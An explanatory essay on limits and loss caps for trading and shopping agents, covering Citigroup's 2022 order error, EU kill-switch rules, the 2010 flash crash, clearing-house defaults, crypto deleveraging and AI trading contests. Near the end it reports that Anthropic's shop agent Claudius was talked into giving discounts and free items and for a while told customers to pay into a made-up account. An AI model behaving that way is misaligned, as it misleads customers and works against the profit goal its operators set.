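Knight's $2 million limit failed because Knight hadn't connected it to anything. The hard blocks at Citigroup's London trading firm did work on May 2, 2022, but they still let through sell orders worth more than 3,000 times what a trader had intended. The firm sold $1.4 billion of European shares in 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest.

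Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks whether large banks and trading firms are financially sound. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the morning almost minute by minute.

### A number in the wrong box

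A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, which would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices. To offset part of that risk, the trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a single instruction that covers many stocks.

The order software had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, and regulators valued the basket of 349 stocks at $444 billion. The confusion over dollars and cents in AP2 could cause the same kind of error.

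The trader checked one figure before continuing. This figure normally showed the basket's value at the previous day's closing price, but the data feed for that price was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the sale the trader wanted. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total. If the software had refused to continue without a price, as Bankr's does, the order would have stopped there.

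### 711 warnings in one list

At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 65 from hard blocks and 646 from soft blocks. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without scrolling down.

The most relevant warning, at the bottom, appeared because the order had triggered the London desk's soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket. But the software lacked the price it needed to calculate that total, so the warning did not show how large the order was. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found."

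The layout doesn't explain everything, because the trader also clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that correctly showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. An AI agent in the same position would probably read all 711 lines, but if it could also override the warnings, the limit would still be soft.

### What each control stopped

The orders then went to Citigroup's trading system, which had controls of its own.

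| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | – | $58 million |
| The trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order software stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system began to sell, then suspended | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped, until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold, from 283 of the orders | – | $1.4 billion |

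The seven rejections were luck, because the system lacked data for those stocks or their markets were closed for a holiday.

The hard blocks stopped 56 percent of the basket, but a cap should be judged by how much it lets through. The main block allowed up to $2 billion of each stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could reach $698 billion without triggering it.

London had no hard limit on the basket's total. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA found that a block of this kind would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup added this block in London 11 days after the error and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million. The limit on the total couldn't be close to $58 million, because the desk handled much larger trades, including the client's that morning, which was worth over $1 billion. But a mistaken basket of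 $3.9 billion would still pass, and if nobody noticed it, Citigroup could accidentally sell nearly three times as much as it did in 2022.

Citigroup also had a hard block that stopped orders sent straight to an exchange from exceeding 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume. Orders that went through its own algorithms, as these did, had only a soft limit. The FCA says that extending the hard block to these orders would also have stopped all of them.

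The loss was small in large part because the trader happened to choose an algorithm that spread the sales over the day in line with normal trading volumes. In 14 minutes, Citigroup sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion in orders the algorithm had received. The trading system also suspended orders in any stock whose price had moved 15 percent since the order arrived, but this suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 percent in March 2020 because of the pandemic's effect on markets, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. A 5 percent threshold would have suspended more orders, though not necessarily most of them, since the European index fell by just over 4 percent.

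### Nobody was watching the right screen

The team that monitored these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48 a.m., eight minutes before the pop-up. Within six seconds of the basket's arrival, the system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering desk, which normally watched clients' orders, didn't pass the alerts on. When European shares fell, its staff phoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why.

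Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. Cancelling the basket took several attempts and about three and a half minutes. At the average pace of $100 million a minute, that delay added around $350 million of sales.

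Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, after discounts of 30 percent for settling. Together, the fines came to about $78 million, so unlike Knight's penalty, they cost the firm more than the error did. The PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator.

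The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls, as had the firm's own risk and compliance staff. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but never followed an order through all of them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in equity derivatives changed a maximum order value in another system 985 times without the approval that Citigroup's policy required. Because traders could change this limit themselves, it was a soft limit, even if it blocked every order above the current value.

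### The EU's rules on limits

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, sets out the controls investment firms need for algorithmic trading. The UK kept a copy after leaving the EU. Firms must block orders outside set price ranges, orders of unusually large value or size, and excessive numbers of messages to an exchange. Like the US market access rule, RTS 6 lets each firm choose the limits.

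Firms must count an order toward these limits as soon as they send it, which Knight didn't do with its position limits. RTS 6 also requires a limit on how many times a trading strategy can repeat. Once a strategy reaches that limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. A similar rule for shopping agents would stop one from ordering the same lamp fifty times, even if each lamp was cheap and the budget was large.

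A firm may still submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorize it. This is a much better model for overriding a limit than Citigroup's soft blocks, which the trader who made the mistake could dismiss with one click.

An alert protects money only if someone acts on it. RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds, and Citigroup's 284 alerts took six seconds at most, so speed was hardly the problem.

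### What a kill switch cancels

Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order, which lets it stop one program without stopping the rest. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, allows a firm to use several switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders at once.

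Brokers and exchanges can have kill switches too, but each can cancel only the orders it handles:

| Who triggers it | What it cancels | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Its unexecuted orders on every exchange | Orders it can't reach because its own systems have failed |
| Broker | Clients' unexecuted orders sent through that broker | Orders a client sent through another broker |
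| Exchange | A member's unexecuted orders on that exchange | The member's orders on other exchanges |

The kill switches that US exchanges introduced after Knight's loss typically let a broker set a ceiling in advance on its exposure at an exchange. Once the broker reaches the ceiling, the exchange cancels its open orders and blocks new ones. This makes the kill switch a hard limit that works while the broker's staff are still looking for the fault. But a broker with a $500 million ceiling at each of ten exchanges can still build up $5 billion of exposure.

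The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires EU exchanges themselves to limit how many orders each member sends per second, check orders before accepting them and have ways of managing volatile prices. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for example when the member can't cancel them itself.

None of these switches reverses a completed trade. Citigroup's trader cancelled nearly $188 billion of unsold orders, but the firm had already sold $1.4 billion of shares instead of $58 million. The $48 million loss was about 3.4 percent of the amount sold, close to the fall in the index, which would be expected if Citigroup bought shares back after prices had recovered. RTS 6 requires firms to plan how they will manage the positions that remain after a shutdown, but a plan can't guarantee the price at which they close those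 positions.

Stopping one half of a paired trade can cause a loss. In May 2018, Citigroup was moving a client's shares from another bank, which meant buying and selling 3,516,027 shares at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two to fit under the limit and sent an order for 2,000,000 shares with no maximum price. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed the closing price up. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

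An agent that exchanges one token for another in two steps has the same weakness. If someone stops it after the first step, the account holder may own a token they never meant to keep.

### The 2010 flash crash

A limit on the basket's total would have protected Citigroup from its own mistake, but it can't protect a market from many traders acting at once, each within their own limits. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, quickly recovered most of the loss and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

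In a joint report that October, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, traced the crash to a mutual fund firm that began selling $4.1 billion of futures at 2:32 p.m. The firm was selling 75,000 E-Minis, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, to protect its investments against a fall in the market. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's algorithm aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

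The 9 percent figure didn't cap how fast the algorithm could sell, because trading volume can rise without any new buyers. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next. If traders then pass contracts back and forth and the volume doubles, it sells 18,000. Something similar happened when high-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought many of the contracts and sold them on, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster, according to CNN Money's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010).

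The trouble then spread to shares. As prices fell, many firms' programs paused automatically. This was a sensible protection for each firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some orders then reached "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody had expected to trade, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that more than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades took place at extreme prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

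CME, which runs the futures exchange, called the fund's order legitimate and pointed out that it made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9 percent while it was executing (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). CME had an interest in saying so, but CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton also concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton's *Crash Cart*, 2010). Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating E-Mini prices that day with orders he meant to cancel. His orders added to the selling pressure, but the feedback between the fund's algorithm and the other programs didn't require anyone to cheat.

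### Price bands and trading halts

Within weeks, the SEC was working with exchanges to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too far. Since 2013, the US has used price bands, which prevent trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent either way. If the average is $100, nobody can trade above $105 or below $95. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. Bands would have prevented the one-penny trades, but they don't cover every security, as UBS found with its four-cent warrants.

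A market-wide halt stops trading in all US shares. The halts in force in 2010 didn't trigger on May 6, according to the joint report as quoted by Benzinga. Regulators have since lowered the thresholds, and a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day. The index fell by more than 8 percent at its lowest point on May 6, so today's rule would have applied.

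The best evidence for halts comes from the crash itself. At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's systems paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The pause gave buyers enough time to return, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. But share prices kept falling for several minutes because the pause covered only the futures.

Critics argue that trading halts trap people who need to sell. Traders who expect a halt may also sell early, which pushes prices toward the threshold. China introduced a market-wide halt on January 4, 2016, and it triggered that day and again on January 7. The second time, trading resumed after a 15-minute pause, and within minutes prices had fallen far enough to close the market until the next morning. The authorities dropped the system that week. Investors were already worried about China's currency, so the halts weren't the only reason for the selling, but they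 didn't calm the market. The first threshold, a 5 percent fall, was also low for such a volatile market, and the second, at 7 percent, was very close to it.

A trading halt can't replace a loss cap, because it slows a fall in prices without limiting how far they can drop. Anyone who holds shares when trading stops still holds them when it restarts.

### Applying the controls to AI agents

RTS 6 already covers some AI agents. A firm is trading by algorithm if a program decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. That program can be a language model, so an investment firm that lets an agent trade on an EU or UK exchange needs limits and a kill switch for it. The rule doesn't protect someone whose agent buys shoes or sends stablecoins.

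Regulators have become less confident that controls within each firm are enough. The Bank of England's April 2025 paper *Financial Stability in Focus* suggested that firms' risk management and existing types of regulation could help contain the risks of agents in banks and insurers. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

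Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to be involved in everything an agent does. Her main worry about trading was that agents might react in the same way to the same event. If 82 firms each let an agent sell up to $50 million of futures, and one alarming headline led every agent to sell the maximum, they would together sell $4.1 billion, as much as the fund sold in 2010, and no firm would have exceeded its limit.

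Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule. The Bank is studying herding in simulated markets with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank. In one project, Logos, AI agents manage portfolios.

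There may still be time to decide, because few financial firms give agents much freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46 percent of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, and Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to increase as agents gain authority. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, whether singly or in groups.

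US regulators are at an earlier stage. The CFTC planned a public discussion for October 28, 2026, on whether and how its rules apply when agents trade for someone else, and the agenda contained no proposals, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

A kill switch for faulty AI models would also need a way to identify their orders. RTS 6 requires a firm to trace each order to an algorithm, but not to the language model behind it. If a bad update to one model affected agents at dozens of firms, an exchange that couldn't tell which orders came from that model would have to halt all traders, including those still willing to buy.

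## Margin accounts that lost more than was posted

A kill switch leaves a trader's open positions in place. If the trader opened them on margin, the loss can exceed what they posted, and someone has to cover the excess.

### From initial margin to forced closing

A trader who posts $1,000 of initial margin, the amount required to open a position, might hold a position worth $10,000, which is leverage of ten to one. The trader gains or loses on the whole $10,000, so a 1 percent price move changes the account by $100.

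The broker then tries to keep the account ahead of its losses:

1. At least once a day, the broker revalues the position at current prices and deducts any loss from the account.
2. If the account falls below a set minimum, such as $500, the broker makes a margin call, which is a demand for more money.
3. If the trader doesn't pay in time, the broker closes the position at whatever price the market offers.

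This works when prices move slowly. If the price moves 3 percent a day against the trader, the account falls to $700 on the first day and $400 on the second. The broker makes a margin call, the trader doesn't pay, and the broker closes the position on the third day with $100 left in the account.

If the price instead jumps 15 percent overnight, the broker cannot close the position at a smaller loss. The trader has lost $1,500 and the margin covers $1,000, so someone else must bear the other $500 unless the broker can collect it from the trader. Letting an agent trade with $1,000 of margin therefore limits the size of the position it can open, but not how much the account holder can lose.

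### The order in which a clearing house pays

On futures and options exchanges, a clearing house stands between every buyer and seller. It collects from the losers and pays the winners, so its gains and losses cancel out as long as everyone pays. If a member defaults, the clearing house still owes the winners. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Counterparty Margin Frameworks* (2017) explains that the clearing house can also lose more if prices move again before it closes the defaulter's positions.

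Clearing houses cover such losses in a fixed order called the default waterfall. They first use the defaulter's margin and its contribution to a shared default fund. Many then use some of their own capital, followed by the other members' contributions to the fund. If that isn't enough, they can usually demand more from the members.

EU rules require enough margin to cover at least 99 percent of price movements over the time it takes to close a position, or 99.5 percent for privately arranged contracts. The default fund, which members pay into, is meant to cover losses from the remaining 1 percent or less, so a member who trades carefully can lose money because of another member's trades.

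### HanMag's mistaken options orders

HanMag Securities was a small Korean broker with about 20 billion won (roughly $19 million) of equity. In March 2013, it licensed a program that traded derivatives automatically. On December 12, an employee made an error entering the program's variables, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*. The firm then traded options on the KOSPI 200 share index at prices far from market prices. HanMag told the Financial Times that it had sent 36,100 orders by mistake. It lost 46.2 billion won, more than twice its equity.

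Margin is designed to cover losses that build up as prices move after a trade. HanMag lost money as soon as it traded, because it bought some options for far more than they were worth and sold others for far less. Collecting margin afterwards couldn't undo those losses. ISDA, a trade association for derivatives dealers, suggested that Korea Exchange (KRX), which also runs the clearing house, require margin immediately when a firm was likely to exceed a set level of risk, trading volume or position size. That would limit how much a faulty program could trade before the firm had to post more margin.

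HanMag couldn't cover its loss, so the other members did. Yoon (2015) reports that KRX covered the loss from its emergency reserves, but those reserves were presumably the members' default fund. *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reports that every member lost part of its contribution and the exchange paid nothing. *CCP failures* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, puts the surviving members' cost at more than $40 million.

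Most of the money had gone to one trader, a US hedge fund that gained about 36 billion won. Some brokers returned what they had made, but the fund refused. KRX could correct a price only if both sides agreed. Foreign traders complained that KRX hadn't cancelled the trades at once, as most exchanges would. A KRX official said HanMag had asked it to cancel only one order. HanMag's bankruptcy trustee sued the fund for 10 billion won and lost in Korea's Supreme Court in 2023. A similar error cost UBS so little because the exchanges cancelled its mistaken warrant trades.

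Korean regulators announced new rules five weeks after the error. The FSC's *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014) gave KRX the power to cancel mistaken trades that threatened settlement, with a penalty fee for whoever made the mistake. It also introduced price bands for futures and options, which would have stopped orders far from the latest price. But a program whose own trades move the latest price can also move the band, much as UBS's child orders raised their own price limits.

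By June 2015, KRX was also seeking a change in Korean law so that its own money would cover losses from a default before the money of members who hadn't defaulted, according to MarketVoice (2015). As in Shavell's model, an exchange with its own money at stake has more reason to take care, in this case by checking how much margin its members post.

### One trader's bet on electricity prices

Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish clearing house, kept capital of its own to absorb losses before its members' money was used. In September 2018, that capital covered only a small part of a loss caused by one Norwegian trader, Einar Aas.

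Aas had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. On September 10, weather forecasts and a change in German policy on carbon emissions widened the gap. Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) reports that the gap in contracts for the following year's power grew by €5.56 per megawatt-hour that day. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and Nasdaq had set its margin to cover a change of about €4.

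Nasdaq made a margin call the same day, which Aas couldn't meet in full, and declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning. It then invited four of its 166 commodities members to bid for the positions. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral Aas had provided, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). Nasdaq covered it as follows:

| Order | Source of money | Amount used |
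|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aas's margin and default fund contribution | All of it |
| 2 | Nasdaq's capital set aside for commodities | €7 million, all of it |
| 3 | Other members' contributions to the commodities fund | €107 million |
| 4 | More of Nasdaq's capital | None |
| 5 | Members' contributions to a fund covering all markets | None |
| 6 | Further payments guaranteed by members | None |

The default used about two-thirds of the members' €166 million commodities fund, and Nasdaq told the members to refill it within days. Aas's portfolio had accounted for less than 5 percent of the initial margin for commodities.

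Aas's positions were within the official position limits, so those limits didn't help. The weakness was in Nasdaq's margin calculation, which used large two-day price moves from the previous year and then halved the requirement on the assumption that Nordic and German prices would keep moving together. Aas was betting on the same thing, so if the prices diverged, he would lose money just when his margin was too small.

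Nasdaq also charged him nothing extra for holding a large share of a shrinking market. Someone selling a few contracts can get about the current price, but someone selling a large share of them has to offer a discount to attract buyers. BIS contrasts this with Lehman Brothers' default in 2008, when a London clearing house closed $9 trillion of interest rate swaps using only about a third of Lehman's margin. Lehman's portfolio was far larger, but it was more balanced and part of an even bigger market.

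A longer price history alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because the €4 change that Nasdaq's margin covered was already two and a half times the largest daily change in seven years. Removing the discount for correlated prices would have helped more. If the €4 included that discount, the full margin would have covered a change of about €8. An extra charge for large positions would have left more money for the cost of selling them.

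### What Nasdaq changed

Nasdaq raised its margins, especially on bets on the gap between two prices, and temporarily added another 200 million kronor (about €19 million) of its own money to absorb losses before the members' funds. In January 2019, it introduced an extra margin requirement for accounts whose losses in a crisis would be large compared with their initial margin. Nasdaq Clearing's *Stress Margin Add-on* (2019) explains that this shifts part of the risk from the members as a group to the account holder. The extra requirement makes margin more like a cap, but the account holder can still lose more than the increased margin.

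Aas was the only private individual among Nasdaq's commodities members. Finansinspektionen's *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), a decision by Sweden's financial regulator, found that Nasdaq had set minimum capital for each category of member, regardless of the size of the member's positions. Nasdaq checked members' finances against that minimum only once a year. It has since barred private individuals, limited members' exposure and begun collecting their financial data quarterly, or monthly for riskier members.

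The regulator also criticized Nasdaq's handling of the portfolio after the auction. Nasdaq had announced that it had closed out the portfolio, but it had taken on a second set of contracts to offset the first, and it kept both until June 2019. The two sets didn't match perfectly, so Nasdaq was exposed to price changes for months longer than the rules allowed. A forced closing isn't complete until someone has taken over the positions or offsetting trades cancel them exactly.

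In November 2018, Nasdaq discovered another fault in its margin calculations. Electricity certificates had switched from euros to kronor in 2015, but Nasdaq had been offsetting them against euro contracts without converting them back to euros. This error, which is like reading a budget in cents as dollars, went unnoticed for three years. On November 26, Nasdaq collected about €50 million too little margin, including €42 million too little from one member. Finansinspektionen (2021) said it had not established any link between this error and the losses from Aas's default.

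The members got much of their money back. Nasdaq paid them around €20 million, and their final losses were 250 to 350 million kronor, or roughly €24 million to €33 million at the rate Nasdaq used in 2018. The regulator fined Nasdaq 300 million kronor, which an appeal court reduced to 250 million, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*.

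### A real cap for retail clients

In both defaults, the clearing house could still pursue the defaulter for the excess. Retail brokers could once pursue their clients in the same way. In January 2015, Switzerland's central bank stopped holding down the value of the franc, and the euro suddenly fell against it. Brokers couldn't close their clients' positions in time, and many retail investors ended up owing their brokers extremely large amounts, according to Reed Smith's *What are CFDs and why have they caused concern?* (2018). These clients had traded contracts for difference (CFDs), which pay the change in an asset's price without the client owning the asset.

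From August 2018, ESMA required brokers to provide negative balance protection to retail clients trading CFDs, so that a client can lose no more than the money in their CFD account. ESMA (2018) described this as "an overall guaranteed limit on retail client losses". ESMA's temporary measures expired in July 2019, but ESMA (2020) reported that nearly every national regulator in the EU had adopted its own by then or soon afterwards.

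ESMA also limited leverage and required brokers to start closing positions once the account fell below half the initial margin for all its open CFDs. In the $10,000 example, the account reaches that point when a 5 percent move against the client leaves $500. The client should keep most of that $500 if the price moves slowly, but if it jumps 15 percent, the client loses the full $1,000 and the broker bears the remaining $500 of the loss.

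The cap applies to the whole account, not to each position. If the client had kept $3,000 in the account and used $1,000 of it as margin, they would lose the full $1,500 and the protection wouldn't apply. Someone who wants to limit an agent's losses to $1,000 should keep no more than that in the account. The protection also doesn't cover professional clients, so a company can't assume that its agent's account has it.

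Brokers that bear losses beyond the posted margin have a stronger incentive to ask for enough margin and close positions early, but they also need enough capital to survive a large price jump. Clients can also profit from the cap. A client could put $1,000 with each of two brokers, then bet $10,000 on a rise with one and $10,000 on a fall with the other. If the price jumps 15 percent in either direction, the client gains $1,500 on one account and loses only $1,000 on the other. The broker holding the losing account pays the remaining $500.

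In the first months of the EU rules, national regulators reported that fewer accounts went into debt and that the debts were smaller, according to Finance Magnates' *ESMA Implies Inspecting Brokers' Pro Clients Practice*. The leverage limits probably explain much of this, because lower leverage makes a loss larger than the margin less likely, while negative balance protection determines who pays the excess. With $5,000 of margin behind the $10,000 position, a 15 percent jump would leave $3,500 in the account.

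### Winners who lost their positions

Cryptocurrency exchanges often let people trade with high leverage and have no practical way to collect a debt from someone they know only by a wallet address. They usually close losing positions automatically and use an insurance fund to cover losses beyond the posted margin. If the fund isn't enough, many use automatic deleveraging, in which the exchange closes the positions of traders on the winning side.

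Suppose one trader posts $1,000 and bets $10,000 that bitcoin will rise, while another bets $10,000 that it will fall. Bitcoin falls 15 percent before the exchange can close the first trader's position. The loser's margin ran out at a fall of 10 percent, so the exchange closes the winner's position at that price. The winner makes a profit of $1,000 instead of $1,500, and the loser owes nothing beyond the $1,000 posted.

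This happened on a large scale on October 10, 2025. At 4:50 p.m., with traditional markets closed, Donald Trump reignited the US trade dispute with China (White, in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*). Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and exchanges closed about $19.2 billion of leveraged positions, according to figures Blockworks quoted. An estimated 87 percent of them were bets on rising prices. Binance alone used about $188 million to cover bad debts, insights4vc reports in *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*.

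Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on a blockchain, closed over $10 billion of positions, more than any other exchange. According to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*, when its usual methods couldn't absorb the losses, Hyperliquid closed profitable bets on falling prices to offset bankrupt traders' losses. It was the exchange's first use of this process, called automatic deleveraging, in over two years.

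Many of the winners were hedging rather than betting on a crash, so they could lose more than part of a profit when the exchange closed their positions. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* points out that closing one side of a hedged portfolio leaves the trader exposed on the other. If the winner in the example also owned $10,000 of bitcoin, gains on one position would normally have offset losses on the other. After the exchange closed the winning position, any further fall in bitcoin would have caused a loss that nothing offset. BitMEX, another exchange, found that the crash hurt professional market makers more than retail traders, because many market makers had used balanced positions of this kind (The Defiant).

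An agent that relies on a hedge can lose money even if it follows its instructions and has enough margin. The account holder can reduce this risk by using less leverage on both positions and having the agent check frequently that both are still open.

FTI also found that Binance closed some traders' positions because it used the price of a token on its own market. The token was supposed to hold a fixed value but had fallen below it there, and the positions would have stayed solvent at other exchanges' prices. As with Lobstar Wilde's tokens, the protection depended on which price the software used.

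Automatic deleveraging has one advantage over the default fund that paid for HanMag, because it settles the loss at once and the exchange doesn't have to ask traders to return money later. FTI considers it better for an exchange than a default or such a clawback. But HanMag's and Aas's fellow members had agreed to contribute to a fund of a known size, whereas a trader with a winning position can't easily predict whether the exchange will close it.

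### Six models with $10,000 each

Eight days after the crash, the research company Nof1 began the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest in which six AI models each traded $10,000 of real money on Hyperliquid. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that each model received numerical market data and traded without human intervention. The models could choose their own leverage, and Hyperliquid allowed up to 40 times on bitcoin.

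Four of the six AI models had lost more than 40 percent of their money when the season ended on November 3, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
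| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. The ranking is weak evidence of which model trades best, because each had only one account for just over two weeks, and a few leveraged bets could decide the result. Newer models have also replaced all six. The size of the losses is more informative, because it shows how quickly an agent with leverage can use up a fixed stake, even without an attacker.

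Nof1 could lose at most $10,000 on each model unless it added money, because Hyperliquid could take what was in the account but couldn't bill Nof1 for more. If a crash like the one on October 10 had cost a model more than its account held, the excess would have fallen on Hyperliquid's reserves or, through automatic deleveraging, on other traders. No model lost its whole stake, so the contest never tested this.

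The cap also didn't protect profits left in the account. DeepSeek's account was at one point up more than $13,000, to over $23,000. It finished at $10,489, a drop of more than $12,500, which is larger than the original $10,000 stake. If Nof1 had withdrawn the first $13,000 of profit, DeepSeek could have lost only the roughly $10,000 that remained. To keep losses limited to the stake, an account holder has to keep withdrawing profits and prevent the agent from putting them back.

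Nof1's second season extended the contest to US shares. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) says the purpose was to observe how models behave under real financial constraints, with their profits and losses made public, rather than to sell a trading tool.

If someone copies the experiment through an ordinary stockbroker, the stake may no longer be the most they can lose. An agent that buys $10,000 of shares outright can't lose more than $10,000. But if it borrows another $10,000 from the broker to buy more shares and they halve in value overnight, the whole stake is gone, and any further fall leaves the account holder in debt. Selling borrowed shares is riskier, because there is no limit on how high their price can rise. If the broker offers no negative balance protection, the account holder would have to get it to block both borrowing to buy shares and selling borrowed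 shares to keep losses within the stake.

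## Losses that involve no payment: a shop run by Claude and a chatbot's promise

An account holder who blocks borrowing can keep an agent's trading losses within its stake. An agent that runs a business can also lose money through the prices it sets, the discounts it gives and the promises it makes. None of these is a payment, so a spending limit doesn't apply to them.

### Claude's month as a shopkeeper

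In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. It could search the web, keep notes and send emails. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

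Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop's net value instead fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The steepest drop came after Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the discounts, Claudius announced that it would end them, but it brought them back within days.

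Some losses never appeared in the accounts. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

### A $40 loss within a $100 limit

Suppose an agent has $1,000 and a limit of $100 per payment. It buys a metal cube for $100 and sells it for $60.

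| Step | Cash | Stock at cost | Net worth | Spending on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Buys the cube | $900 | $100 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Sells the cube | $960 | $0 | $960 | $100 |

The agent has lost $40, but the spending record shows $100, the same amount it would show if the cube had sold for $150. The loss happened at the sale, when money came in.

If the agent keeps repeating this trade, it has $80 left after 23 cubes and can't afford another. The $1,000 limits the loss only because the agent bought the goods with that money. If the account holder had also stocked the shelves with $5,000 of goods, the agent could give them all away without making a payment.

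### The second phase

Anthropic and Andon Labs then gave Claudius better tools and newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on this second phase, says that Claudius could now see what each item had cost and collect customers' money before ordering. Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to make every purchase, and its own spending limit was in effect zero.

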